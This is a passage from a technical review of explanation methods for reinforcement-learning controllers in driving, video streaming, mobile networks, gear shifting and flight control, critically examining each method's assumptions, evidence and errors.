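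In simulated driving on nuPlan, a large public benchmark, CW-Net's results were within 1% of the original planner's on every measure. Its concept classifier found 77% of the scenes in which a concept applied, but only 23% of its positive labels were correct.

The planner can drive well despite such poor labels because the classifier's numbers, like Agua's, may contain useful information unrelated to the concepts' names. Kenny and colleagues call their explanations causally faithful, and they are right that the score depends only on these numbers. That is an advantage over a separate surrogate like Agua, whose concepts have no effect on the controller. But a number labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" may still measure something else.

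On a test course, the car repeatedly braked beside a traffic cone while the value of the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" rose, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still braked at the same place and the value rose similarly. This rules out the cone as the cause. The planner may have wrongly detected a vehicle, but something else at that location could also have raised the value.

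An explanation of the planner can also fail to explain the car's behavior. In tests with a cyclist, the car always stopped safely, yet the probability for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car.

### What the change buys and what it costs

The main benefit of changing the agent is access to its own estimates, including the wrong ones. Yau and colleagues proved that Q-values alone are not enough to determine which future an agent expected. The outputs that Towers and colleagues add recover part of that information by showing when the agent expects a reward, but they do not show which states it expects to pass through.

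The benefit is smaller for actor-critic agents such as SAC-D, whose critics shape the actor during training but play no part in choosing its actions afterwards. SAC-D's designers also warn that the critics' estimates reflect what the agent has learned, which can differ from the true values, so people who rely on them for real decisions may reach wrong conclusions.

The risk of losing performance depends on the design. Freezing most of the network worked well for CW-Net, and SAC-D went from significantly worse than SAC to slightly better after two technical corrections. Knowing the reward's components in advance may also help. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier methods that split a reward without this knowledge made agents perform worse. A loss is therefore possible, as Patel and colleagues say, but their own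 experiment is weak evidence that it is likely.

Even if changing the agent doesn't lower its average score, the operator has a new controller to validate. Suppose a streaming controller scores 50 on every connection, while its retrained version scores 51 on 98% of connections and 1 on the rest. Both average 50, but the retrained version gives one viewer in fifty an unwatchable stream. Most of these trials compare average scores, which would not reveal the difference.

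Decomposed rewards are therefore easier to adopt before a controller has been validated. A team about to train its first controller will have to validate it anyway, so building them in mainly adds training time and some design work. An operator whose controller has already passed a year of live trials would have to repeat those trials.

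## Trials of explainers that need a model of the environment

An operator who cannot retrain a controller can still simulate the effects of its actions. This requires a model of the environment, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The simulation does not change the controller, but an inaccurate model can make the explanation wrong.

### Simulating the alternative a user asks about

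In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (2018), van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues describe an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. The method answers in four steps:

1. Translate the agent's states and actions into terms the user knows. Classifiers turn coordinates into statements such as "next to a wall" and predict outcomes such as "in a trap", which the developer marks as good or bad.
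2. Build a policy that follows the user's alternative.
3. Simulate this policy and the agent's own policy with a transition model, which can be given or learned from data.
4. Translate both simulated paths and report how their consequences differ.

The second step adds a bonus to the agent's Q-values:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

Here Q_t is what the agent learned, and Q_I favours the actions in the user's question. The rewards used to train Q_I are proportional to exp(−(d/σ)²), where *d* is the distance from the current state. They fall to 37% of their full size at a distance of σ and almost to zero at 3σ, so the agent gradually returns to its usual behaviour.

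The bonus has to exceed the gap between the two actions' Q-values. In the three-step stream from earlier, where every trace stalls, medium bitrate has a Q-value of 5.42 and high has 3.53, so high needs a bonus of more than 1.89. But the bonus in the published formula is based on the difference in immediate reward. Both bitrates earn 2 at the first step, so high would get no bonus. A bonus based on the difference in Q-values would avoid this problem.

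Even with a large enough bonus, the new policy may depart from the user's alternative where following it would lose a lot of reward. Van der Waa and colleagues consider this an advantage because the simulation shows how the agent would really behave. But a user who asks what would happen if the agent kept going right may get an answer about a different route.

When the environment is random, the method can follow the most probable transition at each step. If one stream in four stalls, the most probable future contains no stall, so the explanation leaves out the main risk of high bitrate. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that a Markov chain, which keeps the probabilities of different futures, could replace the single path.

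The comparison in the fourth step can also omit a stall. One version reports only the consequences that occur under the agent's policy and not under the alternative. If the agent chooses medium bitrate and high bitrate would cause a stall, this version omits the stall because it occurs only under the alternative. The symmetric difference includes the stall because it lists the consequences unique to either path.

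Van der Waa and colleagues illustrated the method on this one grid and ran a pilot survey about sample explanations. They did not measure how accurate the explanations are when the transition model is learned, and they left more complex tasks to future work.

### Explanations from a causal graph

A causal graph describes less of the environment than a full transition model. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) starts with a graph that a person draws by hand. The graph's nodes are variables, and each arrow shows that one variable affects another when the agent takes a particular action. The paper's main example is a simplified version of the strategy game *StarCraft II*, with nine variables and four actions. Building supply depots and barracks lets the agent produce more units, which can destroy enemy units and buildings.

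The graph shows which variables affect which, but not by how much. The method therefore fits an equation for each arrow's effect using transitions recorded while the agent trains. If the agent builds a supply depot, for example, that transition updates only the equations for building depots.

To answer "Why this action?", the method follows the arrows from the action to the variables that bring rewards. It reports only the first and last links of this chain, so that a long chain doesn't overwhelm the user.

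The explainer answers "Why not that one?" by using the equations to simulate the best conditions for the alternative and comparing them with the current state. In one example, the agent builds a supply depot and a user asks why it didn't build barracks. The agent has one depot, but the simulated conditions for building barracks include three. The explanation is that the agent prefers to have more depots because its goal is to destroy more units and buildings. This tells the user that more depots were needed, but not how much worse building barracks would have been, because the numbers of destroyed units and buildings are the same in both cases.

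Like CrystalBox's forecasts, the explanation doesn't depend on the agent's internal computation, because it is based on the graph of the game and the assumption that the agent is pursuing its rewards.

Madumal and colleagues tested whether the equations could predict an agent's next action. They reasoned that a model that fails at this would not help a person either. Their program estimates how each action would change its variables and predicts that the agent will take the action with the largest change. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for three ways of fitting the equations.

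| Task | Variables | Actions | Linear regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 4 | 2 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 86.0 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 3 | 3 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 69.6 |
| Taxi | 4 | 6 | 68.2 | 74.2 | 67.9 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 8 | 4 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 72.1 |
| Walking on two legs | 14 | 4, continuous | 56.9 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| *StarCraft II* | 9 | 4 | 94.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 |

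Random guessing would score 17% on the taxi task and 25% on *StarCraft II*, so the equations contain useful information. Always predicting the most common action would be a harder baseline to beat, but the results don't include it. The prediction rule also depends on units. A variable measured in milliseconds changes by a thousand times as much as the same variable measured in seconds, so it could determine the prediction unless someone rescales it.

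Linear regression was usually good enough, and fitting it took less than 0.2 seconds on every task. Scores were lowest for the walking robot because the method can't handle continuous actions properly. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) points out that such a model has one equation for every combination of action and variable. Pensieve, with six bitrates and 25 inputs, would need up to 150 equations, and Aurora would need infinitely many.

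Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that someone must supply the graph. A later version, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), uses the same kind of model, so it also needs a graph. For a streaming player, an engineer could easily draw arrows from bitrate to download time, buffer level and stalling, and just as easily forget the arrow from bitrate to throughput. The fitted equations would not reveal the omission.

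### Which methods need an environment model

Patel and colleagues write that earlier approaches to explaining consequences by van der Waa, Yau and Cruz require "precise environment modeling". This is a fair description only of van der Waa's method, and even that method can use a learned model.

| Method | What it needs | Environment model |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Waa and colleagues | Q-values, classifiers and a transition model | Yes, given or learned |
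| Madumal and colleagues | A causal graph and recorded transitions | Partial: a drawn graph with fitted equations |
| Yau and colleagues | Access to the training loop | No |
| Cruz and colleagues, memory | Whole episodes, marked as successes or failures | No |
| Cruz and colleagues, learning | Transitions and a signal for success | No |
| Cruz and colleagues, introspection | Q-values, the final reward and the chance of a random transition | No, apart from that chance |

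Yau and colleagues used simulations only to compare them with their belief maps, which record an agent's expectations during training. In the pole-balancing task, repeated simulations from the same state always gave the same path, while the agent's recorded expectations covered many states. Yau and colleagues attribute this spread to the agent seeing only a rough version of its position and speed, which makes the future harder to predict from the agent's observations than from the simulator's state.

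*Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) explains actions by their probability of success. A robot might tell a user that moving right gives it a 70% chance of reaching a table, which is easier to understand than a Q-value. The paper proposes three ways to estimate this probability.

The memory-based method counts how often the robot took an action in a given state and divides the number of times that led to success by the total. The learning-based method keeps a second table beside the Q-values and updates it after each step:

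$$P(s,a) \leftarrow P(s,a) + \alpha\left[\varphi + P(s',a') - P(s,a)\right]$$

Here α is the learning rate, φ is 1 if the robot has just completed the task and 0 otherwise, and *s′* and *a′* are the next state and action. The table uses as much memory as the Q-table, whereas the memory-based method's records grow with every episode.

The introspection-based method converts a Q-value directly into a probability:

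$$\hat{P} = (1-\sigma)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R} + 1\right)$$

R is the reward for success, and σ here is the chance of a random transition. The formula clips results to the range 0 to 1. It needs no extra memory, but its result depends on the distance to the reward as well as the risk. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that is certain to earn its reward about 22 moves from now has a Q-value of one-tenth of that reward, so the formula gives it only a 50% chance of success.

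Cruz and colleagues trained 20 simulated robots to cross six rooms and compared the learning-based and introspection-based estimates with the memory-based counts. For the three actions in the first room, the introspection-based estimates typically differed from the counts by 8 to 10 percentage points, and the learning-based estimates by 10 to 13. When 10% of transitions were random, the introspection-based estimates differed by 7 to 8 points and the learning-based estimates by 12 to 13. A control made by adding noise to the counts differed by 13 to 16 points in this condition, so the learning-based method did only slightly better than the control.

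The counts are also an imperfect standard, because they include failures from early training. If a robot succeeds in 2 of its first 10 attempts and in all of the next 90, the count gives 92%, though the robot now always succeeds. An operator explaining a finished controller could avoid this by counting only episodes recorded after training.

By the end of training, moving left, moving right and staying put had similar chances of success in the first room. Staying put only delays the robot, so the probability of success doesn't explain why it should move. The discounted Q-value does reflect the delay.

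Cruz and colleagues also applied the introspection formula to a robot arm that sorts objects using camera images. They estimated that picking up an object had a 59% chance of leading to success and moving left had 38%. They did not compare these estimates with the arm's actual success rate. The formula also assumes a single reward at the end, but the arm earns a reward for each object it sorts.

Streaming has no final goal, but an operator could define success as playing the next five chunks without a stall. The first two methods could then estimate the probability of success from recorded streams, although a neural network would have to replace the table.

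### How a small error grows

Suppose a controller chooses 2.85 Mbps for every four-second chunk on a steady 3 Mbps connection, so each chunk takes 3.8 seconds to download. A model that overestimates throughput by 3% predicts 3.69 seconds, which is 0.11 seconds too short. These errors add up, so the model's forecast of the buffer is 0.55 seconds too high after five chunks and 5.5 seconds too high after 50. If the errors were instead independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they would partly cancel, and the typical error after 50 chunks would be about 0.8 seconds.

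In other systems, an existing error can itself grow. If each step adds an error of ε and multiplies the previous error by L, the total after *h* steps is

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{h-1})$$

For the streaming buffer, L is 1 until the buffer runs empty or fills up. If L were 1.1, the total error would be about 6 times ε after five steps and 1,160 times ε after 50. The controller's choices can also increase or reduce the error. Once the predicted buffer is wrong enough to change the chosen bitrate, the simulated actions differ from those the controller would take in the real stream.

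The unknown outside process makes this worse because the model must also predict the connection. Suppose a connection has a 2% chance of collapsing during each chunk, but a learned model puts the chance at 1%. The model is one percentage point off for the next chunk, but over five chunks it predicts a 4.9% chance of a collapse when the true chance is 9.6%, and over 50 chunks it predicts 39.5% instead of 63.6%. Knowing the exact buffer equation doesn't help. The errors also don't cancel within a stream, because after a collapse it failed to predict, the model continues to assume a fast connection for every later chunk.

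Such small probabilities are also hard to learn, because 1,000 recorded chunks would include about 10 collapses at one rate and 20 at the other. Patel and colleagues conclude that no one can currently model the outside inputs with both low bias and low variance.

### Replaying the connection

Replaying traces is a compromise that requires no model of the Internet. It preserves how long a slow spell lasted and what happened before it.

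Replay assumes that the controller's actions would not have changed the recorded inputs. Alomar and colleagues tested this assumption on ten months of Puffer data from five streaming algorithms, covering more than 230,000 sessions and 56 million chunks, all from slower connections. They set aside the data for one algorithm, a simple rule based on buffer level, and tried to predict its buffer levels by replaying recordings from another, BOLA2.

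The predicted buffer levels were closer to those of BOLA2's viewers than to those of the buffer rule's viewers. Replacing the buffer equation with a neural network trained on the logs gave similar results, so the equation was not the main problem. Recorded throughput also differed between the two groups. Puffer assigns viewers at random, so both groups should have had similar connections. The difference is therefore strong evidence that the algorithms' choices affected the recorded throughput.

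Replaying recorded data does not work in some systems. For example, a job's running time depends on the server's speed, so a simulator cannot reuse the recorded time when it sends the job to a different server.

### How CausalSim corrects the recordings

CausalSim, Alomar and colleagues' simulator, separates the effect of the action from the hidden condition of the connection. It can do this because viewers are randomly assigned to algorithms, so with enough viewers, each algorithm gets the same mix of connections. In an invented example, one algorithm always chooses 1.2 Mbps and achieves an average throughput of 2.4 Mbps, while another always chooses 2.85 Mbps and achieves 3 Mbps. If the choice of bitrate multiplies throughput by the same factor on every connection, switching from the lower bitrate to the higher one must multiply it by 3/2.4, or 1.25. A stream that achieved 2 Mbps at the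 lower bitrate would therefore have achieved 2.5 Mbps at the higher one.

Real connections don't all respond by the same factor, so CausalSim uses three neural networks. The first estimates the hidden condition from the action and the recorded throughput. The second tries to guess from this estimate which algorithm the viewer had. The third predicts the next state from the current state, the action and the estimated condition. Training the first network minimises

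$$(o_{t+1} - \hat{o}_{t+1})^2 - \kappa L_{\text{disc}}$$

where *o* is the observed next state, *ô* is the prediction, L_disc is the second network's error and κ is a weight. The minus sign rewards the first network for making the algorithm hard to guess. If the second network can still identify the algorithm, the estimated condition still contains some effect of the algorithm's choices.

Alomar and colleagues prove that a simpler version can recover the missing throughputs exactly under certain conditions. One is that the trial includes at least as many sufficiently different algorithms as the number of actions times the number of hidden factors. With Pensieve's six bitrates and one hidden factor, the trial would need at least six algorithms, one more than the Puffer data includes. The neural version has no such guarantee, so the evidence for it is empirical.

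CausalSim's predictions of stalling rates on Puffer were off by at most 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for ordinary replay and 29% to 187% for the neural network trained on the logs. In a synthetic test of assigning jobs to servers of different speeds, the baseline simulator had a median error of 124%, and CausalSim reduced the average error by a factor of 5.1.

CausalSim still assumes that the algorithm does not affect the hidden condition. That assumption is reasonable for a link's capacity but would fail if an action sent the video along a different route. The method also requires data from a randomised trial, so a company that has only run one streaming algorithm cannot use it.

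### Explanations trained on replayed throughput

CrystalBox's streaming predictor learns from replayed Puffer traces, so it inherits the bias in their recorded throughput.

The invented trial above shows how this could change an explanation. A stream at 1.2 Mbps recorded a throughput of 2.4 Mbps, and an operator asks why the controller didn't choose 2.85 Mbps. The buffer holds five seconds of video. Suppose the controller would stay at the higher bitrate. Replay predicts that each chunk will take 4.75 seconds, so the second chunk stalls for half a second and each of the next three for 0.75 seconds. But throughput would actually rise to 3 Mbps, and each chunk would take 3.8 seconds. The stream would not stall, so an explanation based on replay would be wrong to give stalling as the reason.

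If the recording comes from a high-bitrate stream, replay may instead overestimate the throughput that a lower bitrate would achieve.

CrystalBox's congestion-control tests don't have this bias, because their traces are synthetic. Replay's assumption can still fail on real links, since other senders may slow down when Aurora speeds up.

An engineer could generate CrystalBox's training runs with CausalSim instead of ordinary replay. This would probably reduce the bias, but the published error figures do not measure how accurate the individual explanations would be. Alomar and colleagues note that real data generally cannot confirm a single simulated stream, because nobody can rerun the same connection with another algorithm. They therefore compare groups of viewers, where errors for individual viewers can cancel out.

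An operator could test CrystalBox's forecasts more directly, without relying on replay, by choosing the bitrate at random for a small share of live chunks and comparing the forecasts with what happened after those choices. This would show whether the forecasts for alternative actions are right on average.

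## Studies on testbeds and industrial controllers

Researchers have also tried explainers on controllers built for mobile networks, cars and aircraft. These studies show whether an explainer runs fast enough for such a controller and whether it helps engineers find faults. They used emulators, simulators and recorded data, and none ran on a public network, on a road or in the air.

These studies also cannot show how often explanations mislead, because nobody knows the correct explanation for each controller decision. Researchers could estimate this rate by planting known faults in controllers and counting how often an explainer identifies the wrong cause, but none of these studies did so.

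### A graph of actions and their effects

A mobile operator can divide a base station's capacity into slices, each reserved for one kind of traffic. *EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) explains a controller that manages one slice for broadband, one for large numbers of connected machines, and one for traffic that needs very short delays. For each slice, the controller decides how many of 50 resource blocks (units of radio capacity) to reserve and which of three scheduling rules to use.

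The system takes ten readings of the bitrate, packets sent and queue length in each slice, 90 numbers in all. An autoencoder, a separate network, compresses these to nine before they reach the controller. SHAP applied to the controller alone can attribute a decision only to these nine unnamed numbers. An analyst could instead treat the autoencoder and the controller as a single function and apply SHAP to the original 90 inputs, but this would take even longer. Decision trees also did poorly, predicting the controller's action correctly in only 19% to 59% of cases.

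EXPLORA uses only logs to build a graph in which each node is an action, a particular combination of blocks and scheduling rules. Each node stores the distributions of bitrate, packets and queue length that followed the action, and an edge connects each action to the next one. EXPLORA then sorts the transitions by whether the controller changed the blocks, the scheduling rules, both or neither, and fits a small decision tree that links each type of transition to changes in the measurements.

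For a version of the controller that favours broadband, Fiandrino and colleagues report that changing only the scheduling rules has minor effects, changing only the blocks lowers the bitrate, changing both raises it, and repeating an action changes nothing.

The published tree, which is based on only 21 data points, gives weak support for two of these statements. Only two of its end points represent changing the blocks alone, and each contains a single case. Where the controller changed both, the bitrate fell in eight cases and rose in five, so the summary's claim that changing both raises the bitrate is misleading.

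The experiments ran on Colosseum, an emulator that connects real radio hardware through simulated radio conditions. They included 42 users and seven base stations, placed like those of a real network in Rome.

EXPLORA can also replace the controller's actions, which the researchers call steering. If the controller chooses an action whose recorded reward is below the recent average, EXPLORA substitutes the action with the best record among those that have followed the previous action. Steering raised the median bitrate by 4% and the tail of the distribution by 10%.

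Fiandrino and colleagues used the opposite rule for a version of the controller that favours short delays. This rule picks actions with a lower expected reward, and the longest queues became shorter. An action that reduces delay should have earned this controller a higher reward, so the result suggests that its reward measured delay poorly.

### Fewer nodes through symbols

EXPLORA's graph can have up to 31,752 nodes, because there are 1,176 ways to divide 50 blocks among three slices and 27 combinations of scheduling rules. *SYMBXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to 180 by replacing exact numbers with symbols. A symbol might mean that the number of blocks rose from one range to another, or that the bitrate stayed in the top quarter of its past values.

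The graph is smaller partly because it describes each slice separately, so it doesn't show that blocks given to one slice come from another. Operators often want to know this when they look at how capacity is divided.

Duttagupta and colleagues compared the same two versions of the slicing controller. The version meant to favour short delays kept the delay-sensitive slice's queue short only slightly more often than the broadband version did. They concluded that changing the reward weights was not enough to produce the intended behaviour, which agrees with EXPLORA's odd result.

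They also studied a controller for a base station that can serve several of seven users at once. Users with similar radio channels interfere with one another, so the system sorts them into groups. The tests replayed recorded indoor channel measurements. Replay is more reliable here than in streaming because choosing which users to serve does not alter the channels.

SymbXRL can steer this controller by replacing its actions with ones that earned higher rewards in similar past states. The median reward rose by 11.76% over ten test episodes, compared with 0.07% when the researchers used the tree-based method Metis instead.

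In another test, they prohibited the controller from serving user 6 for about 500 steps. SymbXRL searched for similar past states in which the controller had left this user out and chose the most rewarding action from them. The total reward was higher than the original controller's, while simply deleting user 6 from each action lowered it. However, steering raises the reward even without a prohibition, so this comparison does not show how much excluding user 6 reduced the reward. Measuring that would require a comparison with a steered controller that was free to serve everyone.

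*Interactive Explanation and Steering of DRL Agents for Massive MIMO Scheduling* (2025) demonstrates a dashboard that displays SymbXRL's explanations in real time and lets an operator steer the controller.

### Separating measurements from forecasts

Some controllers receive forecasts as well as measurements, and an operator may want to know which of the two led to a decision. *SIA* (Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) addresses this using symbols with up to three parts: the direction of the latest change, the current level and the forecast trend.

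In one example of SIA's labeling, throughput has just risen from 12.3 to 15.7 Mbps. The change is larger than 5%, so SIA labels it "increasing". The new value is at the 72nd percentile of past values, in the fourth of five levels, "high". The forecasts for the next four steps fall from 14.9 to 9.7 Mbps. This slope is at the 23rd percentile of past slopes, so SIA labels the trend "dropping".

SIA labels a forecast "dropping" if its slope is in the lowest 40% of past slopes. If most past forecasts rose steeply, it would therefore give that label to a forecast that rises slowly. Showing the forecast beside the symbol would keep users from thinking that it falls.

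SIA keeps a separate graph for each measurement. Each graph has at most 45 nodes, one for each combination of three directions, five levels and three trends. Its edges record the controller's actions and their average rewards. Ten measurements therefore require at most 450 nodes, while a single graph of every combination across the ten could have more than 10¹⁶.

Graphs that each plot one measurement cannot show how measurements jointly affect the controller's choice. Suppose a controller chooses high bitrate when exactly one of two signals is on, and all four on/off combinations are equally common. Each graph would show high bitrate half the time whether its signal was on or off, so neither signal would seem to matter.

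### Calculating an influence score

To explain one decision, SIA gives each measurement *k* an influence score:

$$IS_k = \delta_k \sum_a P_k(a)\,\ln\frac{P_k(a)}{P_\varnothing(a)}$$

P_k(a) is how often the controller chose action *a* in the past when this measurement had its current symbol. P_∅(a) is the average of these frequencies over all the measurements. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the first distribution is from the second. The factor δ is 1 if the controller has now chosen the most common action for this symbol, and it decreases as the chosen action gets further from the most common one.

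In an invented example, a streaming controller has chosen medium bitrate over high. The average frequencies are 0.6 for medium and 0.4 for high.

| Measurement | Past frequency of medium | Past frequency of high | Divergence | δ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.226 | 1 | 0.226 |
| Buffer | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Last bitrate | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.184 | 0.61 | 0.111 |

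For throughput, the calculation is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226. The last bitrate would usually have led to "high", so δ reduces its score.

If all three measurements had a frequency of 0.9 for medium, the average would be 0.9 and every score would be zero, even though each measurement would be strongly linked to medium. The score therefore shows which measurement differs from the others, not how strongly each is linked to the decision. Comparing each measurement with the controller's overall action frequencies would avoid this problem.

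Jabbari and colleagues describe the scores as causal, but SIA calculates them from logs without changing any input. A measurement that has no effect on the controller's output can therefore get a high score if it is correlated with one that does.

### How long an explanation takes

| Explainer | What it explained | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | One decision by a streaming controller | 0.65 milliseconds |
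| SHAP | The same task | 141 milliseconds |
| LIME | The same task | 159 milliseconds |
| EXPLORA | A slicing controller's behaviour in an experiment | 2.3 seconds |
| SHAP | A slicing controller's behaviour with at least four users | 26 hours |

SIA is more than 200 times as fast as SHAP and LIME because it looks up past frequencies, while they have to run the controller on many altered inputs. The comparison covers only speed because the methods measure different things.

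The difference matters most for fast control. The mobile-network controllers in these studies belong to a class that acts every 10 milliseconds to one second. An explanation that takes 141 milliseconds is too slow for a controller that acts every 10 milliseconds but fast enough for one that acts every second.

SIA also needs enough history to fill its graphs, so its first explanations are unreliable. Jabbari and colleagues suggest filling the graphs from recorded traces before using them.

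### Faults in a streaming agent and a scheduler

Jabbari and colleagues used SIA to study versions of Pensieve on recorded network data. One version received bandwidth forecasts. To see which inputs its choices were related to, they calculated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

This revealed a possible fault in how the agent received its forecasts. Its bandwidth input listed three past values, the current value and four forecasts, while its throughput input listed seven past values and the current one. The agent's choices were most closely related to the bandwidth forecasts for the next two steps. For throughput, the strongest relation had shifted to the value from two steps ago, which is sixth in its list, the same position as the bandwidth forecast for two steps ahead.

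Jabbari and colleagues inferred that the agent had learned to rely on positions in the list regardless of what time they represented. They designed a new agent that received seven past values, the current value and four forecasts for each of bandwidth, throughput and delay. The table compares both forecasting agents with one that received no forecasts.

| Agent | Change in reward | Change in bitrate |
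|---|---|---|
| Original forecasting agent | +1.7% | +1.8% |
| Redesigned agent | +3.4% | +9.0% |

The diagnosis is plausible, but the improvement doesn't confirm it. The new agent also received forecasts of throughput and delay, which the old one lacked, and used a different forecasting model. Giving the old agent consistent lists without adding forecasts would have been a better test.

The bitrate also rose much more than the reward. If the reward used the bitrate itself as the measure of quality, as in Pensieve's simplest version, the penalties for stalling and quality changes must have grown, because with unchanged penalties a 9% higher bitrate would have raised the reward by at least 9%. Some viewers might not consider the new agent an improvement.

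The other fault was in the reward of the controller that schedules seven users. Half of this reward is for the data sent and half is for fairness, measured by Jain's index, which equals 1 when all users have received the same amount. The index uses each user's total since the start, so individual decisions soon barely change it. If two users have received 10 units each, giving one of them 10 more lowers the index from 1 to 0.9. If they have received 100 units each, the same decision lowers it only to 0.998.

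SIA's graph showed that the controller most often gave all its resources to the group with the best channels, for an average reward of 0.73. When it gave this group 85%, the average reward was 0.80. Jabbari and colleagues explain the controller's preference partly by the fact that users from more than one group were present in only 17% of steps. In 72% of those steps, the controller diverted resources from the best group, which caused interference. They attribute this behavior to the reward.

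The index's loss of sensitivity is a real flaw, verifiable from the formula. The two average rewards are weaker evidence because they come from different situations. Replaying the same channel measurements with both allocations would show which one is better. The researchers did not train a controller with a corrected reward.

### When an explainer starts to make decisions

SIA's optional action refiner can override the controller. It finds the symbols for the current state and the forecast, then looks up which action had the highest average reward when a measurement moved from one symbol to the other. If that average exceeds the average for the controller's choice by more than a set margin (3% in the experiments), the refiner uses that action instead.

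The refiner raised the total reward by 25.7% on the slicing controller, which ran in Colosseum, and by 12.0% on the scheduling controller. EXPLORA's steering raised it by 1.8% on the slicing controller. Each check took a third of a millisecond, and neither controller needed retraining.

The refiner leaves the network's parameters unchanged but alters the controller's actions, so the proof that an explainer cannot lower performance does not apply to the refiner. An operator has to validate the controller and refiner together before switching the refiner on.

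This validation should check the effects of two of the refiner's rules. The refiner takes the replacement action from the first measurement whose graph offers a sufficiently better one, even if the other measurements favour a different action. If the graph has no record of the controller's chosen action in the current state, the refiner counts that action's expected reward as zero. When recorded rewards are positive, the refiner may therefore override an action just because it is unrecorded, even though the controller may have chosen it because the situation was unusual.

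Much of the gain may come from repeating actions that worked well before, rather than from forecasts. SymbXRL's steering uses no forecasts, yet it improved the scheduling controller by 11.76%, compared with 12.0% for the method that uses them, although the tests were not identical. The original controller was probably not making full use of its past experience.

A higher total reward also doesn't show that every slice benefited. Guo, Zhong and colleagues point out in *Towards Transparent 6G AI-RAN* that operators need evidence that an action meets hard limits before it takes effect, and that post-hoc explanations make a decision plausible without guaranteeing that it meets those limits. One of their examples is an error rate below one in 100,000 for delay-sensitive traffic. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 300,000 independent transmissions without an error.

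### A gear-shifting policy in 30 entries

The safety standard for automotive software, ISO 26262, makes no provision for machine learning, so engineers still use look-up tables that they can inspect. *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering* (Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues, 2025), a study with Bosch Engineering, turned a neural network for automatic gear shifting into such a table.

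The network chooses a gear from the car's speed, the engine speed and the position of the accelerator pedal. Its reward penalises fuel use and deviations from a prescribed speed. Laflamme and colleagues ran it on all one million combinations of 100 values for each input and fitted a decision tree to its outputs. They then built a table, using the tree's thresholds to divide each input into ranges. A tree with three levels had two thresholds for car speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal, so the table had 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries.

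The controllers were tested in simulation on the same standard American driving cycle used to train them. A fault is a deviation from the prescribed speed by more than the permitted tolerance.

| Controller | Fuel economy (miles per gallon) | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 46.50 | 8 |
| Three-level tree | 40.88 | 0 |
| Existing shifting map | 38.76 | 8 |

The tree kept only 27% of the network's fuel saving, although it followed the prescribed speed better. Laflamme and colleagues chose this example because it was the smallest tree that beat the existing map, so other three-level trees may do worse. On other driving cycles, three-level trees generally had lower and more variable fuel economy than the networks, while six-level trees behaved much like the networks.

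Sampling every combination of inputs keeps the tree from fitting only the training cycle, but it includes combinations that cannot occur, such as motorway speed with the engine barely turning. A three-level tree has at most eight leaves, so if some cover impossible states, fewer are available for real driving.

Reading the table revealed a strange entry. Above about 40 km/h, with the pedal no more than halfway down, the table gave eighth gear at every engine speed except the highest, where it gave fifth. In the test, the tree shifted down to fifth when the network stayed in eighth. The fault was therefore in the tree, not the network, as with VIPER's tree for the simplified *Pong*. Laflamme and colleagues suggest that engineers change the fifth-gear entry to eighth and check the result.

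The network and the tree both changed gear much more often than the existing map. Laflamme and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which did not account for comfort or wear, and propose adding both in future work. A simple plot of the gears over time was enough to reveal the frequent shifting.

They also ran the table in the original vehicle simulation, using it to choose a gear every 2 milliseconds instead of every half second, but they have not yet tested it in a car.

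### SHAP on a flight controller that keeps learning

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen (2023) studied a controller that steers a simulated Cessna Citation, the type of business jet in Lemos's experiments, and continues to adjust its parameters in flight. The other controllers in this section have finished learning, apart from some extra training during EXPLORA's steering experiments. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen used a version of SHAP that reads the network's internal values and assumes that its parameters are fixed, so they chose periods in which the parameters changed by less than 10%.

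The aircraft had to follow a varying pitch rate close to a stall, or a varying roll rate while flying partly sideways. Aircraft respond in complicated ways in these conditions, so the researchers expected complicated control rules. But when they plotted each input's SHAP value against the input's value, they got almost straight lines. The controller seemed to multiply each input by a constant and add up the results.

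They then checked this explanation with a method that other studies could copy. They built a controller from the straight lines, gave it the recorded flight states and compared its commands with the real ones. The commands matched closely for roll but poorly for pitch. In the slower pitch test, the real elevator movement contained a second rhythm that the straight-line controller did not reproduce at all.

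Small changes in the parameters caused this. When de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen divided the faster pitch test into ten shorter periods, the lines within each period were nearly straight, with slopes that differed between periods, and the reconstruction improved. The lines bent slightly only during recovery from a stall. The researchers compare this behaviour to gain scheduling, in which engineers switch between simple controllers as flight conditions change.

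The evidence that the controller behaves linearly is stronger in this test than in the slower one. Each of the ten periods covered about four cycles of the manoeuvre, and so a wide range of states. In the slower test, the researchers divided a single cycle into six parts, each covering such a small range that almost any smooth rule would look linear.

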